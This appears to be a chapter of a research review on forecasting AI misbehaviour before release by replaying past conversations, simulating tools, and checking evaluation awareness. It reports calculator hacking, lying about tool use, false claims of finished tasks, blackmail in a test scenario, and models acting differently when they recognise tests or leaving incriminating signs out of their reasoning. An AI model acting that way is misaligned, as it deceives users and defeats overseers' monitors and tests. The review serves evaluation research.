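They scored each forecast with a formula that penalises it for making the outcome seem unlikely. If a forecast gives a rate of p, and K of N real replies misbehave, then

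penalty = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

The simulation had a lower penalty than "no change" in 11 of the 20 categories of misbehaviour, but its average penalty was slightly higher. A significance test recalculated the average difference between the two penalties after reversing the signs of the category differences in every possible combination. About two-thirds of these combinations favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the real result did (p = 0.66), so the test does not support the claim that simulation is better.

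A few common faults dominate the average, so the result doesn't show that simulation is worse, either. Excluding invented facts would have made the simulation perform better than the alternative, while excluding lies about tools would have made its shortfall two and a half times as large.

OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), emphasises the categories whose real rates changed by at least 1.5-fold. In eight of those 11, the simulation came closer to the real rate than a forecast of no change. In the rest, it was closer in only three of nine. But this split favours the simulation in the first group, where a forecast of no change is wrong by at least 1.5-fold by definition. Developers also can't make the split before release, because they don't yet know which rates will change that much.

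The developer knows how large a change the simulation predicts, but even a large predicted change can be wrong. For GPT-5.4, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least 1.5-fold in eight categories. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in five and in the opposite direction in three. Comparing two simulated rates, as the researchers did, may give a more reliable warning than comparing a forecast with a real rate.

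Two other figures are less impressive than they sound. Across all 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. Some faults are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of "no change", and the median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

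The simulation is still useful because a forecast of "no change" can never predict a rise in misbehaviour, or a kind of misbehaviour the last model didn't show.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a fault of this kind, called calculator hacking. The model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched the web, so a user might believe it had consulted a source. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to increase its reward in training in a way the developers didn't intend.

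Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before the release. The old conversations didn't have to contain the fault, because GPT-5.1 produced it when replying to them. This is encouraging, but it is a single, fairly common fault that the researchers already knew about when they ran the audit. They describe the result as only limited evidence that the audit would detect other new faults.

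The simulation then failed badly on the same fault in GPT-5.4. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. It also predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, when the rate actually roughly tripled. A developer relying on the simulation would have wrongly concluded that the problem had almost disappeared.

### Separating two sources of error

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own conversations as well as in GPT-5.2's. With its own conversations, the context is the right one, so apart from chance, any difference from the real rate must come from the replay's software and tools. The difference between the two replays shows the effect of using older conversations. The two effects multiply:

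forecast / real rate = (rate in old conversations / rate in own conversations) × (rate in own conversations / real rate)

Suppose a model's real rate of misbehaviour is 30 per 100,000, but its rate is 10 when it replays its own conversations and 12 when it replays older ones. The mismatched environment cuts the rate to a third, and using older conversations then raises it by a fifth. The forecast is therefore 12 per 100,000, or 40% of the real rate. The two errors only partly cancel here, but if they cancelled more fully, the forecast could look accurate even though both parts were wrong.

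For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they ran the model through different software than the live product uses. They have since corrected this. Calculator hacking may be especially sensitive to such differences because it consists of misusing a tool. Tools are also hard to reproduce because web pages and files may have changed since the original conversation.

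Judging by the 2.5-fold figure, better engineering could remove the worst errors, but only forecasts for later models can confirm this. The check needs real conversations with the new model, so it comes too late to correct that model's forecast. However, a developer can run the same check on the current model before the release. For example, the simulated harassment rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000, while the real rate was about 56. This gap would have been a good reason to distrust the low forecast for GPT-5.4, which was 36.5 when the real rate turned out to be 63.4.

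Conversations also change while a model is in use. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions during these periods, so users may not have caused all of the variation. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think using only the most recent ones would have been better.

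### Failures too rare to appear

Some failures matter even if they almost never happen. If a model does something catastrophic once in every 10 million conversations, the chance that it never does so in a simulation of 1 million is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^−0.1 ≈ 0.90

A developer would therefore have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the simulation would need about 30 million conversations. In a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, the same failure would happen about ten times daily.

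An audit may miss a failure that appears only once among hundreds of thousands of replies. In their plan for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would reliably notice a new fault only if it appeared at least ten times. The audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new faults. Under that assumption, this rules out only new faults that occur more than about once in every 35,000 replies.

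Known faults are easier to count because each has its own grader, but OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. Forecasts are imprecise even for faults ten times as common. A fault that occurs once in 20,000 replies would appear about ten times in 200,000, and chance alone could make the estimate about 60% too high or too low (at 95% confidence).

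The researchers suggest oversampling the conversations in which a failure is most likely, then correcting for this in the estimate. Suppose the failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations happens only when users ask about medicines, and 1% of conversations are about medicines. Its rate in those conversations is then one in 100,000. A simulation of 1 million of them would produce about ten cases, with a less than 0.01% chance of producing none. The developer would then divide the measured rate by 100 to get the rate for all conversations.

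This only works if the developer knows which kinds of conversation can trigger the failure. A sample containing only conversations about medicines would miss any cases where the same failure happens when people ask about tax. OpenAI therefore presents the method as an addition to tests in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

### What outside auditors can do with public conversations

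Outside researchers can't normally see ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 of the public WildChat conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024.

On average, the WildChat forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. An auditor could use them to tell common faults from rare ones, but they are not reliable enough for choosing between two similar models.

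*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Of the WildChat forecasts, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is a wide range, but the highest rate was about 10,000 times the lowest. In the replays, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about its real rate, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

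The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times as large as for the other kinds, but this is hard to reconcile with the 3.6-fold average error they give for all misleading behaviour, so the size of the gap is unclear. There was also a significant difference on a second measure. WildChat would plausibly be a poor basis for these forecasts, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and few resemble the long tasks with tools that agents now carry out.

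Companies don't usually publish their models' private reasoning, which is another obstacle for auditors. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misleading behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know how sure the model was. They also ran the models with the same safety systems as the live product. An auditor who uses a company's programming interface may not have those systems, which would add to the error.

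Anyone can use public conversations, unlike private ones, to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat messages, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

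Sheahan and Carroll see two possible explanations for this agreement. Models that behave badly in ordinary chats may also behave badly when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using an older OpenAI model as the judge barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out a bias shared by both judges.

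Neither ranking uses real traffic, so the comparison doesn't show that WildChat predicts how often other companies' models misbehave in live use. Those companies would have to check the forecasts against their own records, as OpenAI did. Outside auditors could also work inside a company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week arrangement, agreed in November 2026, for Transluce to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

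### What the graders and old conversations leave out

The private conversations came only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, and traffic from programs that call the model directly. A company's customer-service agent would normally be one of these programs, so the published rates are weak evidence of how such agents behave. The company could apply the same method to its own records if it had enough of them and could reproduce the agent's tools.

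The researchers used the same automatic graders before and after the release, so they tested only whether the simulation predicts what the graders will flag. If a grader misses half of all lies, a forecast can match the measured rate and still be half the true rate.

Some of the graders also depend on the model's private reasoning. To flag an invented fact, for example, the grader looks for signs in the reasoning that the model treated the claim as untrue. If a new model stops writing down those signs, the measured rate will fall even if the model invents facts just as often. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, but the company still used a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks as part of its evidence that the model was better aligned.

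Old conversations also contain only what people asked of an old model. This mattered little for GPT-5.4, which was similar to GPT-5.2, but a model with new tools or much greater abilities may attract different requests. If people had learned that ChatGPT couldn't manage their bank accounts, few would have asked it to, so replaying their conversations would reveal almost nothing about how a new model behaves once it can move their money.

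## Simulated tools, and agents that recognise a test

The largest error in OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT conversations concerned a tool, and some agents do little except use tools. A single run by a coding agent can contain hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on files or services that earlier calls changed. If developers rehearse such an agent on live systems, it could delete data or leak secrets. A copy avoids that risk but will lack much of what the live systems contained at the time, such as a queue of bug reports or a server that was down. Williams and colleagues tried using a language model to simulate the tools instead. In any artificial setting, though, the agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

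### A language model in place of the tools

The researchers used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI's own staff had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had been the agent in these runs. As in the ChatGPT replays, an unreleased model, here GPT-5.5, took over at the employee's last request. Whenever GPT-5.5 called a tool, GPT-5.4 supplied the response, with the help of four aids:

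- The original run. If GPT-5.5 made the same call as the original agent, the simulator could return the same result, including any temporary failure. For a similar call, it could adapt the original result.
- The codebase as it stood at the time. The simulator could run commands on this copy and return the real output, as long as the commands needed nothing outside it.
- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, which showed what each tool's output normally looks like.
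- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator could look up what a request would probably have returned.

Suppose GPT-5.5 has to fix a bug and tell a colleague. When it edits a file and runs the project's tests, the simulator does both on a copy of the project. When it looks up the bug report, the simulator fetches the report through a read-only connection. When it posts a message to the colleague, the simulator returns a confirmation like the chat program's without sending the message.

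To measure realism, the researchers showed a detector, also based on GPT-5.4, the conversation and two versions of what happened next, one real and one simulated. The detector had to pick the real one. When the simulator had none of the aids, the detector picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. When it had all four, the detector did so 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that the two versions were equally convincing. Each aid the researchers tested seemed to help on its own, and the benefits added up. The researchers had also tuned the detector, improving it and the simulator in turn over eight rounds.

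As a second check, GPT-5.4 repeated its own runs, this time with simulated tools. According to OpenAI, its rates of misbehaviour were just about within the margin of error of those in the original runs. This evidence is more direct because it concerns the behaviour developers want to forecast, although the margins are wide for rare failures. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but Williams and colleagues don't compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour.

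### Why a convincing run can still be wrong

The detector could score near 50% by guessing, or by being reliably right about half of the runs and reliably wrong about the other half, for instance because it mistook real network failures for invented ones. The average may also hide differences between runs. Williams and colleagues note that the original run is less useful when the new agent takes a very different path. The simulator therefore has the least guidance when a new model does something new, which is when developers most need it to be accurate.

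The detector also had access only to what the tools returned, and a tool can return a correct message even when the underlying record is wrong. In Yusuf Rossi's case, the first exchange changed the order's status, which is why the second exchange failed. A language model simulating the shop's tools could confirm the first exchange correctly without changing the status. It would then accept the second exchange, and the agent would appear to have succeeded.

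Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured how often models make this kind of error. They gave seven models the records of a software system, a tool call and the tool's program code. Each model had to predict the tool's message and every change to the records, and the researchers ran the code to get the right answers. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Changes to the records | Message correct | Records correct |
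|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% |
| 1–2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3–6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7–12 | 26% | 4% |

When a call changed one or two things, the model usually got the message right but the records wrong. All seven models scored almost perfectly when a call changed nothing, but a model that always predicts no change would score 100% on those calls.

The test is strict because a single wrong value counts as a failure, and some values, such as the time of the call, may have been impossible to work out from the records. The models also answered without reasoning first. OpenAI's simulator avoids part of the problem by running commands on a real copy of the code. The problem remains for outside services, because with read-only access no real program keeps track of what the agent has sent or changed.

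### Training agents with invented tools

Developers also train agents on simulated tools, because real ones take a lot of engineering to connect and maintain. *CM2* (2026) calls this the dominant approach. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), a language model receives the tools' specifications, the run so far, an example run and the required format, and writes what the tool would return. It can generate whole runs for an agent to imitate, or answer the agent's calls one at a time during reinforcement learning. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), a small language model invents the tasks, plays both the user and the tools, and judges the results, so any misunderstanding these roles share could go uncorrected.

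There is little evidence on how well such agents do with real tools. *GenEnv* (2025) describes the most relevant result, from Wang and colleagues (2025), who used a language model to generate the screens of a user interface and how each screen changed after an action. Agents trained on these screens rivalled agents trained on real interfaces.

That is the right comparison, but interfaces may be a favourable case. An agent learning where to click may need only a plausible next screen, whereas one that handles orders or payments must learn how its actions change the records, and its reward often depends on those records. If the simulator loses track of a change, training can penalise a correct action or reward a mistake, and the tool's message would not show the error.

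Another approach is to have a language model write the environment once, as a program with its own database. Ordinary software then carries out the agent's actions, much as in τ-bench. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) describes such offline environments as cheaper and faster than real tools, but says that building reliable ones has usually taken much manual work. Generating the program automatically reduces that work, and the program will keep its records consistent. But if the model has misunderstood a company rule, every practice run will contain the same mistake.

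### How easily models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can mean recognising a test, saying so in reasoning, or acting on it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses the difference between the three.

Williams and colleagues measured the first two in GPT-5.2. To measure recognition, they had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and classify it as real use or a test. They also had one monitor search the model's private reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and another look for metagaming, which is any reasoning about oversight, such as what an evaluator might like. The table compares real and replayed conversations with some ordinary tests, including tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developers didn't intend.

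| | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Across all the ordinary tests, the detector classed 98.9% to 100% of runs as tests. Its reasoning suggested it relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms in real traffic mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

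The low figure for replayed conversations is reassuring but not surprising, because only the last reply was new and GPT-5.2 was replying in its own old conversations. The result doesn't show that a fully simulated customer or office would pass as real.

Even this detector would usually be wrong when it flagged a conversation as a test in live use. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, 100,000 conversations would include 100 tests, but the detector would also flag about 5,400 real conversations, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. An agent that behaved differently whenever it classified a conversation as a test would mostly do so with real users, so the effect should be visible in live traffic.

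Tests are harder to recognise when real use resembles them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. In a separate comparison of coding sessions from real use, six models' answers averaged about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (real use) to 1 (a test). The 5.4% for ChatGPT conversations may therefore be a poor guide to coding agents.

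Li and colleagues also found that how real a transcript looked depended partly on which model had written it. Sessions with Claude models looked more real to every judge than those with GPT or Gemini models, even after the researchers replaced up to nine of the last messages with new ones. An auditor comparing a model's reactions to tests and real use should therefore take the real conversations from that model's family.

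### Saying so and acting on it

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. On AIME, the detector recognised almost every run as a test, but GPT-5.2's reasoning rarely referred to oversight while it solved the problems. Mentions of testing also varied between alignment tests. In the scheming category, nearly all of them came from one of the 15 tests, on sabotaging a safety evaluation, where 43.68% of runs included such a mention. In eight of the other 14, the model never mentioned a test.

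*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that each of six open-weight models had a pattern of internal activity that distinguished test questions from ordinary chat. But when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The strength of the pattern barely predicted which outputs would contain such a sign (the correlation was always below 0.19). The pattern may partly reflect the format or subject of the questions, since ordinary chats and honesty tests differ in both. However, strengthening it made four of the models more likely to say that they were in a test, so it has some connection with awareness.

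Searching a model's reasoning for mentions of testing is therefore not enough to show that a test is valid. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (notes on the kind of data a piece of code expects) more often in tests than in real use. They then removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning. One model still used type hints 7.0% more in tests, and another 65.3% more. Because the researchers trained this habit, the experiment shows that models can behave differently in tests without mentioning them, but not how common this is.

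Evidence is mixed on whether models act on their awareness of being tested. In Williams and colleagues' study, monitor models also scored from 0 to 100 how much metagaming had affected the model's decisions. The average was 50.5 in scheming tests, 72.7 in reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real traffic. These scores are another model's interpretations of the reasoning, and they don't show what the agent would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

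Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that raising or lowering this awareness inside several open models significantly changed their safety behaviour, with effects that differed between models. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements about being in a test had little effect on what they did. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models changed how often they complied by more than one percentage point depending on whether they thought their answers were being observed.

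A model that recognises a test may behave as it would in real use, but developers can't assume this. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

### Telling an agent that its situation is real

One way to study how an agent's beliefs affect its behaviour is to keep the task the same and change only what the agent is told about it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) did this with a well-known scenario in which an agent reads and sends a company's emails and sometimes resorts to blackmail. The agent was a further-trained Qwen3.6-27B. In some runs, the agent was told in its prompt that the mailbox was a live corporate account.

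Without this statement, the agent used blackmail in 13 of 120 runs. With it, the number was 8, 13 or 20, depending on where in the prompt the statement appeared. The largest change, from 13 to 20, is less than six percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine, so the statement had no clear effect. But even without the statement, the agent said it was in a test in only five of 120 runs, so there was little suspicion to remove. The statement might have more effect on an agent that is usually suspicious.

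Adding realistic details may also be the wrong approach. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness of being tested in similar scenarios depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was.

### Telling an agent that its counterpart is human

Agents sometimes react more strongly to being told whom they are dealing with. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 64 agents play students in a simulated school. Each agent repeatedly chose one of 13 ways to share points between two other students, and received none itself. Low-numbered options favoured the first student, high-numbered options favoured the second, and option 7 treated them equally or nearly so. When the two students came from different groups, the first was always from the agent's own group.

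In one condition, both groups consisted of randomly assigned agents. In the second, the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. The table shows the average option chosen when the two students came from different groups.

| Cost to the other group's student | Other group are agents | Other group described as human |
|---|---|---|
| More than the own-group student gains | 4.67 | 6.73 |
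| About the same as the gain | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Less than the gain | 2.84 | 6.95 |

In the middle row, option 7 gives both students 12 points, while option 4 gives 15 to the agent's own group and 9 to the other. The agents therefore clearly favoured their own group when the others were agents. When the researchers described the others as human, the favouritism disappeared, and the agents chose no differently than they did between two members of the same group.

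The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, and no real people took part. The instructions called everyone a student, so the word "human" may have acted as a hint to be fair without changing what the agents believed. The experiment shows that a description of the counterpart can change an agent's choices, but it does not show how an agent would behave if it concluded on its own that the counterpart was human.

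Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested 28 models on a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess about 33. If they have all worked this out, the best guess is about 22, and continuing this reasoning leads to 0. Kim told each model that it was playing against humans, other AI models or AI models like itself, for 50 rounds each.

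Twenty-one of the models guessed lower against AI than against humans. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Most of the seven exceptions were older or smaller models. Kim interprets the change as self-awareness, but a model could also guess lower because it expects AI players to reason further ahead than people do. Either way, these models changed their strategy when a single phrase about their opponents changed.

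This matters for rehearsals with simulated customers, who often write in a recognisable style. If an agent identifies a customer as another model, it may bargain harder or explain less than it would with a person. Results with simulated and real customers could then differ partly because of that identification, even if the simulated customers behaved just as real ones would. Researchers could measure this effect by giving an agent the same customer messages twice, labelled once as a person's and once as a model's, and comparing its next replies and tool calls.
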